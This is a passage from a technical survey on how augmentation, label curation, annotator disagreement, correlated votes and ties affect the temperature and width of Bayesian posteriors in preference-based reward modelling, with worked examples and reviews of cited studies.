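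Augmentation matters because it changes how much each label counts. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) show that when a sampler picks one of K altered copies of an image at random at every step, it converges to a posterior in which each copy's likelihood is raised to the power 1/K. If the network's predictions on the copies are unrelated, the original image counts as only 1/K of a label, and lowering the temperature T restores the rest. In their experiments, simple flips worked best at T = 1, random crops at 0.01 to 0.1, and a very diverse set of alterations at 0.0001 or below. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) likewise concludes that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct for augmentation.

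Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built valid likelihoods for augmented data and still found that cooling helped. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the labels badly, and that all three factors change how much label noise the model assumes.

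### Assumed noise and the best temperature

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested the role of assumed noise using Gaussian-process regression. This method puts a prior directly on functions and has an exact formula for the posterior, so sampling error could not affect the results. They generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them under three assumed noise levels. With the correct level, T = 1 predicted best. When they assumed a standard deviation of 1, temperatures below 1 predicted better, and when they assumed 0.01, temperatures above 1 did.

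In this model, tempering multiplies the predictive variance by T and leaves the predicted mean unchanged. It can therefore correct an error that the wrong noise level causes in the width, but not one it causes in the mean. The same was true in the angle example with uneven features.

Adlam and colleagues argue that standard priors for classifiers imply too much label noise for benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, whose creators filtered out unclear images and checked the labels. They measure the implied noise by the model's probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. In one two-class example, this probability fell from 2% at T = 1 to 0.4% at T = 0.01. They also found that cooling improved a Gaussian-process classifier on CIFAR-10, though they had to sample because classification has no exact formula.

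### What one label implies

In regression, the modeller sets a noise variance. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the softmax, the standard likelihood for classification, has no such setting. Bradley–Terry is the softmax for two options, and its β can serve as that setting only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards.

Kapoor and colleagues examine how much label noise is implied by the softmax by treating the class probabilities themselves as unknowns with a uniform prior. After one label, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, the many-option version of the Beta distribution. The observed class then has a mean probability of 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes that is about 2%, far too low for a carefully checked label. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 100 increases the mean to 50.5%.

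With two options, one vote for A turns the uniform prior on p into a Beta(2, 1) distribution with mean 2/3, which is also the predicted probability that a second annotator agrees with the first. Tempering with a power η changes this probability to (1 + η)/(2 + η), or 80% at η = 3. β has no effect under this prior, because the unknown is p. With a standard normal prior on Δ instead, β does have an effect, and the probability of agreement rises from 59% at β = 1 to 85% at β = 5.

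Kapoor and colleagues also offer the noisy Dirichlet model, which changes the prior, as an alternative to tempering. For two options, it replaces the uniform prior on p with Beta(α, α). A small α means that nearly everyone is expected to choose the same option, but that it could be either one. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood did best at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model with α = 10⁻⁶ did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. When they corrupted some of the labels, the best values of T and α changed with the amount of corruption.

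These two remedies are hard to distinguish on a benchmark with one label per image, because α = 0.01 and η = 100 both predict 99% agreement for a single vote between two options. They differ clearly when ten votes split seven to three. The prior with α = 0.01 then gives p a standard deviation of 0.14, close to what a uniform prior would give. Setting η = 100 counts the ten votes as a thousand, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.014. Tuning η on single labels and then applying it to repeated votes could therefore produce an interval ten times too narrow.

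### The November 2026 study of priors

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, re-examine whether the prior could cause the cold posterior effect. They tested four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven approximate inference methods on three image datasets without augmentation. They tempered the prior and likelihood together, from T = 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with three runs per setting.

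The results depended heavily on the method of approximation and little on the choice of prior family. Cooling helped most with methods that approximate the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and much less with methods that train a set of networks and push them apart.

This weakens the case against simple priors, at least for these methods and with the priors' scales held fixed. It also gives another possible reason why cooling helps, since a low temperature may compensate for a crude approximation. A temperature tuned on an approximate reward posterior therefore can't be taken as a measure of annotator noise. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the likelihood or use a near-exact sampler, so their results leave the noise explanation open. They also did not try temperatures above 1.

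### Should noisy preferences widen the posterior?

Preference labels are noisier than the labels on benchmark images. Two careful people rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a frog, but they often disagree about which of two similar answers is better. Adlam and colleagues' regression result suggests that a model that assumes too little noise should be warmed rather than cooled. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians had mostly studied temperatures above 1, to slow the posterior's concentration when the model is misspecified.

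Suppose a second annotator agrees with the first on only 60% of pairs, less than the two-thirds that a uniform prior on p implies. Either a power of η = 1/2 or a Beta(2, 2) prior would match that figure. The Beta(2, 2) prior could mean that most options are close in value. It could also mean that annotators are careless while the rewards are as spread out as before, in which case β falls from 1 to about 0.63. The next table applies each account to the seven-to-three vote.

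| Account of the 60% agreement | Mean of Δ | Standard deviation | Relative width | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior on p, β = 1) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 89% |
| Each vote carries half the evidence (η = 1/2) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 79% |
| Most options are close in value | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Annotators are careless (β = 0.63) | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 87% |

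All three accounts make the model less sure that A is better and increase the posterior's relative width. Its absolute width, however, shrinks if the options are close and grows if the annotators are careless. Warming the likelihood gives the least certain answer, and it is the right correction only if the votes aren't independent evidence, for instance because annotators copied each other or the modeller derived several comparisons from one ranking. We can't tell from the rate of agreement alone which account is true.

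## How should the votes of disagreeing annotators be counted?

When several annotators judge the same pair and disagree, the modeller must decide how much evidence their votes provide. The modeller can discard the pair, replace the votes with a majority label, count each vote as if it were independent, or model influences that push all the votes on a pair in the same direction. These treatments give different posteriors from the same votes.

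Suppose 300 annotators with β = 1 judge one pair in 100 panels of three. The true reward difference Δ is 1, so each annotator picks A with probability p = 0.73. In a typical outcome, 39 panels choose A unanimously, 43 choose A by two votes to one, 16 choose B by two to one, and 2 choose B unanimously. A gets 219 votes and B gets 81. If the votes are independent, the modeller should enter all 300 votes. With a flat prior, the curvature rule gives a posterior that peaks at 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

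### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Suppose the modeller keeps a pair only if S independent annotators agree on it. They all pick A with probability p^S and all pick B with probability (1 − p)^S. The normalisation that turned a likelihood power into a rationality coefficient in the previous section applies here too, so a kept label favours A with probability

p^S / [p^S + (1 − p)^S] = σ(SβΔ).

The filter multiplies the actual rationality of the kept labels by S, because a kept label is wrong only if all S annotators made the same mistake. In the example, 39 of the 41 unanimous panels choose A, which is 95%, while a single annotator chooses A only 73% of the time. A modeller who treats each kept label as one vote at β = 1 infers a reward difference of about 3 instead of 1.

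*A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) describes the same filter but gives a kept label the likelihood p^S, without dividing by the chance of agreement. Annotators agree more often when the options are far apart, so a pair's survival suggests a large difference, whichever option won. The likelihood p^S includes that evidence, whereas σ(SβΔ) takes survival as given and uses only which option won.

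It is legitimate to count a pair's survival as evidence, but then the discarded pairs count too, since each suggests that its options are close. Aitchison's full likelihood includes the chance of disagreement for every discarded item, which is 3p(1 − p) for a panel of three. If nobody recorded those items, the likelihood averages this chance over everything the researchers might have drawn. Aitchison notes that this average is impossible to compute in practice and that tempered posteriors leave it out. The next table shows how much the omission matters in the example.

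| Reading of the 41 unanimous panels | Peak of Δ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2.97 | 0.73 |
| Three votes each (p³) | 2.97 | 0.42 |
| Three votes each, plus the 59 split panels | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| One label each at triple rationality, σ(3Δ) | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Without the split panels, the likelihood p³ narrows the posterior around the wrong value, leaving the truth almost five standard deviations away. With varied pairs and freely scaled rewards, the fitted rewards are also S times too large. This doesn't affect rankings, but the relative width is still too small by a factor of √S, because the model treats 41 labels as 123 votes that happened to agree. If the discarded pairs are lost, σ(SβΔ) is the better choice because its posterior has the right centre, though it is wider than the complete votes would give.

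The same caution applies to looser filters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of language-model answers, leaves out examples with high disagreement. Anyone who uses such data with a β measured on single annotators assumes too low a rationality.

### Aitchison's experiments

Aitchison proposed the filter as an explanation of the cold-posterior effect. On this account, each benchmark label represents several annotators who agreed, and lowering the temperature gives the label the weight of all their votes.

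A simulation with a Gaussian-process classifier supports the idea. Aitchison kept only the points on which all S simulated labellers agreed and trained with the ordinary one-labeller likelihood. When the test points had to pass the same filter, the best temperature was roughly 1/S. When the test also included the discarded points, with S = 4, the best temperature stayed near 1, so cooling did not help.

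Aitchison tested cooling on real images from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image. One network trained on 2,500 randomly selected images and another on 2,500 from those with the most agreement. Cooling changed the test error by about a factor of three on the high-agreement images and by only about 20% on the random ones. Aitchison also used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cooling had a very large effect with one label per image and a much smaller effect with all 50. This second result is less informative than it looks, because fifty labels make the likelihood about fifty times stronger, which is nearly what cooling does. Aitchison acknowledges this but replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels anyway.

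Finally, Aitchison added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels. As the noise increased, cooling stopped helping and then began to hurt, so that temperatures near 1 predicted best. Curation explains this well, because random errors destroy the near-certainty that filtering creates. But the result also fits Adlam and colleagues' simpler account, in which cooling helps whenever the model assumes more noise than the labels contain. Neither explanation gives a reason to cool a posterior based on unfiltered preference votes.

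### Taking the majority

If three independent annotators vote, the majority picks A with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p). Dividing the log-odds of that probability by Δ gives the effective rationality of the majority label. It is 1.5β when the options are nearly equal, 1.53β at βΔ = 1, and 1.67β at βΔ = 3, and it approaches 2β for very clear pairs, where a wrong majority requires two mistakes. So no single coefficient exactly describes majority labels in a dataset that mixes close and clear pairs.

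In the example, the majority favours A in 82 panels and B in 18. Treating these as 100 single votes at β = 1 gives a posterior with a peak at 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.26. With the correct formula for a three-vote majority, p²(3 − 2p), the peak returns to 0.99 and the standard deviation falls to 0.16. Using all 300 individual votes gives a standard deviation of 0.13.

The remaining difference is information that the majority label has lost. For any yes-or-no label with probability P, the Fisher information is the squared slope of P, as a function of Δ, divided by P(1 − P). The slope of p²(3 − 2p) is 6βp²(1 − p)². At Δ = 0 the slope is 0.375β, so the majority label contains 0.5625β² of information per panel, compared with 0.75β² for the three separate votes. A correctly modelled majority label therefore keeps 75% of the information. It keeps 62% at βΔ = 1 and only 17% at βΔ = 3, where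 the majority is almost always right and the rare dissenting votes provide most of the evidence about the size of Δ.

Reducing votes to a majority label loses more information as panels grow. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that, with m votes on each of many varied pairs, fitting majority labels instead of every vote increases the variance of the estimated direction by a factor of order √m. The reason is again the supply of near-equal pairs. Near equality, a majority of m votes behaves like one annotator with a rationality of order √m, so the majority label is predictable except on about 1/√m of the pairs. Up to constants, with sixteen votes per pair, the posterior is twice as wide when fitted to majority labels as when fitted to every vote.

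Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and on all votes. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 comparisons of language-model answers, with four annotators each. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, and the model trained on all votes gave it 0.67. The ratio of the log-odds is 1.9. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.72, and the ratio was only 1.2. The differences are in the expected direction, but averages over a trained network's outputs are a crude test of the formula.

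### Entering the share of votes

A soft label is the share of annotators who prefer A, such as two-thirds. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses this share in the usual loss in place of a 0 or 1. If every pair has m votes, the best-fitting rewards are the same as with separate votes, but each pair counts as one label instead of m. Using this loss to form a posterior therefore amounts to raising the likelihood of the votes to the power 1/m. In the example, the posterior's peak stays at 0.99 and its standard deviation grows from 0.13 to 0.23.

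The paper compared soft labels with majority labels for a three-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref. The majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but on PPE-P it was less accurate and much too confident. Its Brier score there, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.295, compared with 0.236 for soft labels and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. One would expect this kind of overconfidence from a model that treats the reliability of a majority as that of one person.

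### Votes that share an influence

Annotators' errors are often correlated. Everyone who judges a pair may see the same answer first, follow the same ambiguous guideline, or believe the same confidently stated mistake. Treating every vote as independent ignores this correlation.

Code a vote as 1 for A and 0 for B, so that its variance is v = p(1 − p), and suppose any two votes on the pair have correlation ρ once the reward difference is taken into account. The variance of the sum of m votes is then

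mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

When m votes have correlation ρ, it takes 1 + (m − 1)ρ of them to match one independent vote. For three votes with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 2, so the three count as one and a half independent votes. A posterior that treats them as independent is too narrow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Adding annotators can't raise the effective number of votes above 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a thousand votes on one pair count as no more than two independent votes.

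A matching likelihood power is 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. It equals 1 at ρ = 0, where counting votes separately is correct, and 1/m at ρ = 1, where soft labels are correct. For three votes with ρ = 0.5, the power is one half, and the standard deviation in the example would be 0.18, between 0.13 for independent votes and 0.23 for soft labels.

A more explicit model adds a random term u, shared by everyone who judges the pair, to the log-odds βΔ. If the options are evenly matched, β = 1 and u has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between votes is about 0.17, and three votes count as 2.2 independent ones. For a correlation of 0.5, u needs a standard deviation of about 2.6. Any number of votes on a single pair can determine only the sum βΔ + u. To separate βΔ from u, the modeller needs many pairs whose rewards depend on the same few weights. If votes on the same pair then deviate from the model's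 prediction in the same direction more often than chance allows, they share an influence.

In the example, when all the panels judge the same pair, a panel of three splits with probability 3p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is 59% for independent votes and 29% at ρ = 0.5. If each panel judges a different pair, unusually frequent agreement could mean either that the votes are correlated or that most of the pairs are clear.

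Labels from the same person can also be correlated, and even a weak correlation matters when each person supplies many labels. Suppose 20 annotators label 100 pairs each, and personal taste gives each annotator's labels a correlation of 0.05 in the evidence about some weight. The factor is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 labels count as about 336, and a posterior that treats the votes as independent is 2.4 times too narrow for that weight.

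### How much annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about language-model answers. Zhang and colleagues classified 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 as disputed, meaning that annotators favoured different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. They read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified request to 20% and 22%. Factual errors or broken outputs, which one annotator might have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disputes reflect taste or interpretation more than carelessness.

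Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, each of which has votes from two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, on a scale that includes ties. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Ordinary noise could produce all of the reversals, so that figure doesn't show that experts and crowd workers want different things. Suppose all four annotators share one reward function and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the two pairs will contradict each other in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² of cases, or 11%. To detect a real difference between the groups, one would have to compare this reversal rate with the rate between mixed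 pairs, each made up of one expert and one crowd worker.

Another of Jha's results is harder to explain as simple noise. Under the Bradley–Terry likelihood, disagreement should fall as the gap between the options grows. Jha divided the comparisons into thirds by the difference in overall quality between the two language models, and the annotator groups' majority labels differed in 48%, 50% and 51% of cases. This pattern is only suggestive, because a model's overall quality is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

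For each of 107 questions, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked three people from a group of 20 in Malaysia whether each of three answers was acceptable. At least two answers had majority support on 79% of the questions, so picking a single winner discards answers that most of the panel accepted. But participants accepted answers 65% of the time, and independent random judgements with that acceptance rate would have given a similar figure, 80%. The 79% is therefore not evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, and Chua and colleagues base that claim on the participants' written reasons. It does suggest that a forced choice would often have split votes between answers that people found equally acceptable.

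### Asking the same person twice

When annotators disagree, researchers can't tell from a single vote per person whether individuals are inconsistent or consistently hold different views. To distinguish the two, they have to ask each person the same question more than once.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for answers to people's own ChatGPT queries. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If each person picks their preferred answer with a fixed probability p, the chance of two matching choices is p² + (1 − p)², so 68% implies p = 0.8. The true value may be somewhat higher, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. Participants repeated 74% of their "much better" preferences and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.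 The paper nevertheless trained and tested its reward model on strong preferences only. Like a unanimity filter, that selection probably raises the actual rationality of the labels that remain.

Moral choices seem more stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some pairs for two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions and saw each of six pairs twice per session. On one pair the answers split 53% to 47%, yet on average each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

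If every annotator had chosen at random with the same 53–47 odds, a person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 59% of their 20 answers on average. Most of the disagreement on this pair therefore came from stable differences between people. On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, annotators repeated their own answers more than 99% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often on pairs with many trade-offs, as the Bradley–Terry likelihood predicts for close options. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering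 fewer factors. A fixed reward with random errors can't reproduce this drift, so fitting a low β to these answers would treat changes of mind as noise.

Two further studies used ratings instead of choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were. Each person's ratings were stable when they saw a pair again in reverse order, but the correlation between different people's overall ratings was only 0.47. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found less stability in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such an annotator may have no preference to measure, and lowering β correctly removes most of the evidence.

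Dropping inconsistent annotators can also move the posterior's centre. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't neutral noise. But random answers on such a scale average 50, so noise alone would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks don't detect annotators who interpret the same criterion differently. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass.

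### An average that nobody holds

When a modeller pools people who consistently disagree, as in the kidney pair, strong opposing preferences can look like near-indifference. As a simplification, suppose 54% of people favour patient A, 46% favour patient B, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are then +1.85 in the first group and −1.85 in the second. The pooled votes split 53 to 47, or log-odds of 0.12.

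If all 82 people had answered 20 times, there would be 1,640 votes. Treating them as independent gives the pooled log-odds a standard deviation of 0.05 and a 99% probability that people favour A. Under the two-camp assumption, two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.53. This multiplies the variance by 11, so the votes count as about 150 independent votes and the standard deviation rises to 0.16. The probability that people favour A falls to 76%.

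Correcting for the correlation gives the posterior for the pooled value the right width, but with enough people it still narrows to a point at 0.12. No one in either camp has a log-odds near that value. The posterior narrows despite the gap between the camps because it describes a single number, the reward that best predicts a randomly chosen person's vote, and votes from more people determine that number more precisely.

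The pooled reward need not even agree with most people. If 60% of people choose A 60% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 95% of the time, A gets only 38% of the votes. The pool favours B because the minority is more consistent. (With three or more options, pooled votes can also form cycles.)

Liu and colleagues assume that annotators differ only in rationality, and recommend choosing the candidate answer with the highest lower confidence bound. The loss from this rule, compared with always picking the best answer, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. That guarantee requires a best answer that all annotators share. When two groups want different things, the confidence intervals still narrow with more labels, but they narrow around a compromise between the groups.

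A hierarchical model separates the two kinds of spread. It gives each person their own reward function and estimates how those functions vary. Uncertainty about the average falls as more people vote, while the estimated variation between people settles at its true size, here a standard deviation of about 1.8 in log-odds. Fitting such a model requires annotator identities and several labels per person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly divides variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and the way particular annotators respond to particular items. In its case study, difficulty alone did not explain most of the disagreement, and both annotator components were important.

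An ordinary reward model can represent a dispute only through the margin between two answers, and this doesn't work well. Zhang and colleagues found that their models gave disputed pairs margins much like those of agreed pairs, even when trained on every vote. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, had an average margin of 1.57 on agreed preferences, 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly favoured opposite answers, and 0.86 on agreed ties. When they used small margins to identify disputed pairs, Bradley–Terry models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5.

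The alternative model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. It treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These thresholds also fix the scale of the rewards. The model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable, and it predicted individual preferences about as accurately as before. The variance it learns describes how much annotators differ about an answer, so it can't replace the width of a reward posterior.

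## What do ties do to the width?

An annotator declares a tie by judging two answers equally good, whereas in the split votes of the last section every annotator picked a side. People declare more ties when the options are close, so a tie is evidence that the reward difference Δ is near zero. The Bradley–Terry likelihood can't use this evidence. Its probabilities for "A is better" and "B is better" sum to one, so a tie has probability zero whatever the rewards are.

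Some developers therefore drop ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when training Llama 3. Other developers force annotators to choose a winner. A third group counts a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice at Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote on the answers. The remaining option is to use a likelihood that gives ties their own probability.

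### Two models of a tie

Write z = βΔ for the log-odds that Bradley–Terry assigns to A. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that an annotator perceives z plus some random noise, and declares a tie when the perceived difference is within a threshold c of zero. With logistic noise,

P(A) = σ(z − c), P(B) = σ(−z − c), and P(tie) is the remainder.

In 1970, Roger Davidson started from two requirements. The odds of A against B should stay at e^z, as they are without ties, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two wins. These give

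P(A) = e^(z/2)/S, P(B) = e^(−z/2)/S, P(tie) = ν/S, where S = e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) + ν.

Each model has one extra parameter, which sets the probability q that an annotator declares a tie between two equally good options. Setting z = 0 gives q = (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1) for Rao–Kupper and q = ν/(ν + 2) for Davidson. If equally good options tie a third of the time, e^c = 2 and ν = 1.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model can be split into two steps. The annotator first decides whether to pick a winner, and is more likely to pick one when the options are further apart. If they pick one, they choose A with probability σ(z), as in Bradley–Terry. The Rao–Kupper model can't be split this way, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and which option wins.

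The two models also give a tie different weights. In the Rao–Kupper model, P(tie) is a constant times P(A)·P(B), so a tie has the same effect on the posterior as one win for A and one win for B. In Davidson's model, P(tie) is a constant times the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a win for each. With a flat prior, β = 1 and q = 1/3, a single tie gives Δ a standard deviation of 1.86 under Rao–Kupper and 3.42 under Davidson. One Bradley–Terry vote each way gave 1.81.

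All of this assumes that the modeller knows q. Suppose that 110 annotators prefer A, 90 prefer B and 1,800 declare a tie. If q is unknown and this is the only pair, Davidson's model attributes the ties to the annotators' tendency to declare them, and its best estimate of Δ is 0.20, the same as if nobody had declared a tie. If q is already known from other pairs to be one third, the estimate falls to 0.03. So in Davidson's model, ties are evidence that a particular pair is close only if q is roughly the same across pairs.

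### What the shortcuts do near equality

Suppose the options are nearly equal, so that z is small. Under Davidson's model, the votes that remain after dropping ties follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the scale of the rewards is right. Under Rao–Kupper, the log-odds among the remaining votes are

ln[(1 + e^(c+z)) / (1 + e^(c−z))] ≈ (1 + q)z.

Dropping ties therefore makes the annotators look more rational by a factor of 1 + q. When the options are close, an annotator is likely to pick a winner only if noise pushes the perceived difference past the threshold, which happens more easily on the better option's side. For very clear pairs, the log-odds instead exceed z by about c, so the factor falls towards 1. This means no single coefficient describes a dataset that contains both kinds of pair.

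Counting ties as half-wins, by contrast, makes the inferred difference too small. This method fits Bradley–Terry to A's average score, where a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. Near equality, the average exceeds one half by (1 − q)z/4 under Davidson but by z/4 under Bradley–Terry, so the inferred difference is 1 − q times the true difference. Under Rao–Kupper the factor is 1 − q².

Half-wins also distort the width. Under Bradley–Terry, each score has a variance of 1/4 at equality, as a coin flip does. But a score of ½ adds no variance, so the actual variance is (1 − q)/4. This makes the posterior's standard deviation too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − q) under either model.

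When a third of comparisons are ties (q = 1/3), dropping the ties multiplies the apparent rationality of Rao–Kupper annotators by 1.33. Counting each tie as half a win for each side multiplies Davidson reward differences by 0.67 and makes the interval 22% too wide. The next table applies each treatment to 300 annotators, of whom 110 prefer A, 90 prefer B and 100 declare a tie. It assumes β = 1 and a flat prior, and uses the curvature rule.

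| Treatment | Peak of Δ | Standard deviation | Relative width | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.150 | 0.106 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Ties dropped | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Ties as half-wins | 0.134 | 0.116 | 0.87 | 88% |

The two tie models give absolute widths that differ by a factor of 1.33, but the same relative width. At equality, the information per vote is β²(1 − q)/4 under Davidson and (1 + q)² times that under Rao–Kupper, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of 1 + q under Rao–Kupper. The estimate is smaller by the same factor, which leaves the relative width unchanged. For close options, the choice of tie model, like a change of β, therefore matters only if something else fixes the unit of reward.

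The half-win posterior has the smaller standard deviation of the two shortcuts, but it is still too wide, because its scale has shrunk by a third and its width should have shrunk more than it did. If Davidson's model is right, a modeller can correct both errors near equality by assuming a rationality of (1 − q)β and raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 − q). Without the change to the rationality, adding votes makes the error in scale larger relative to the posterior's width. With 30,000 votes in the same proportions, the half-win posterior would be almost six standard deviations from the Davidson estimate.

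At q = 1/2, these results hold at every reward difference, because Davidson's model then gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry votes at half the rationality, with a tie when the two votes split. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo's chess rating rule, which awards half a point for a draw, is implicitly based on Davidson's model with this tie rate, up to a scale factor. A Bayesian who scores ties as half-points should therefore count each game twice.

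Dropping ties loses almost no information when the two options have nearly equal rewards, because a small change in Δ then barely changes the chance of a tie. Ties carry more information when the rewards are far apart, because a tie is then unexpected. Under Davidson's model with a known q of 1/3, dropping ties discards 8% of the information at βΔ = 1, 25% at βΔ = 2 and 44% at βΔ = 3.

### Should annotators be able to declare a tie?

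The effect of forcing a choice depends on what annotators do when they would rather declare a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that annotators flip a fair coin, and derive the resulting error under the Rao–Kupper model. On average, the coin flips give the same scores as half-wins. The inferred reward difference is always closer to zero than the true one, by at most ln[(1 + q²)/(1 − q²)]. This bound is 0.22 at q = 1/3, so the distortion matters most for close pairs. The interval has the right width for the shrunken value, because the coin flips add enough variance to match the Bradley–Terry model.

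But annotators might follow a faint impression instead of flipping a coin. In Rao and Kupper's account, annotators without a tie option would pick whichever side their noisy perception favours, and so would choose A with probability σ(z). Davidson's first requirement suggests the same. Bradley–Terry would then be exactly right for forced choices.

If forced annotators do behave this way, the two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether to offer a tie option. Near equality, a forced vote contains β²/4 of information. A Rao–Kupper vote with a tie option contains (1 − q)(1 + q)² times as much. The gain is largest at q = 1/3, where the vote contains 19% more information and the posterior is 8% narrower. Above q = 0.62, the tie option reduces the information. Under Davidson, the tie option always reduces the information near equality, because people use it in place of an informative choice.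 Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of annotators, one with a tie option and one without.

### Training language models on ties

Experiments on ties in language-model training mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward by how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model.

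Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation with a known true reward. They generated Rao–Kupper labels and trained the same neural network twice, once with the tie model and once with Bradley–Terry after breaking each tie with a coin flip. The tie model's average error in reward differences was smaller by 0.021 at q = 1/3 and by 0.035 at q = 0.82. They report only these gaps, not the errors themselves, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is relative to the error.

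They also propose a correction for datasets without ties. As they describe it, the algorithm assumes the model's current reward difference has been shrunk, stretches it to compensate, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. This seems backwards. If forced labels reflect shrunken differences, the loss should use a shrunken version of the model's reward difference. Stretching it instead would make the learned rewards shrink twice.

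The correction nevertheless improved accuracy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. A model with 160 million parameters ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with an assumed q of two thirds, compared with 53.3% for ordinary DPO. In a larger model, the corrected version won 56% of decided comparisons with one language model as judge and 54% with another. Because the correction may be in the wrong direction, these gains don't support the theory behind it.

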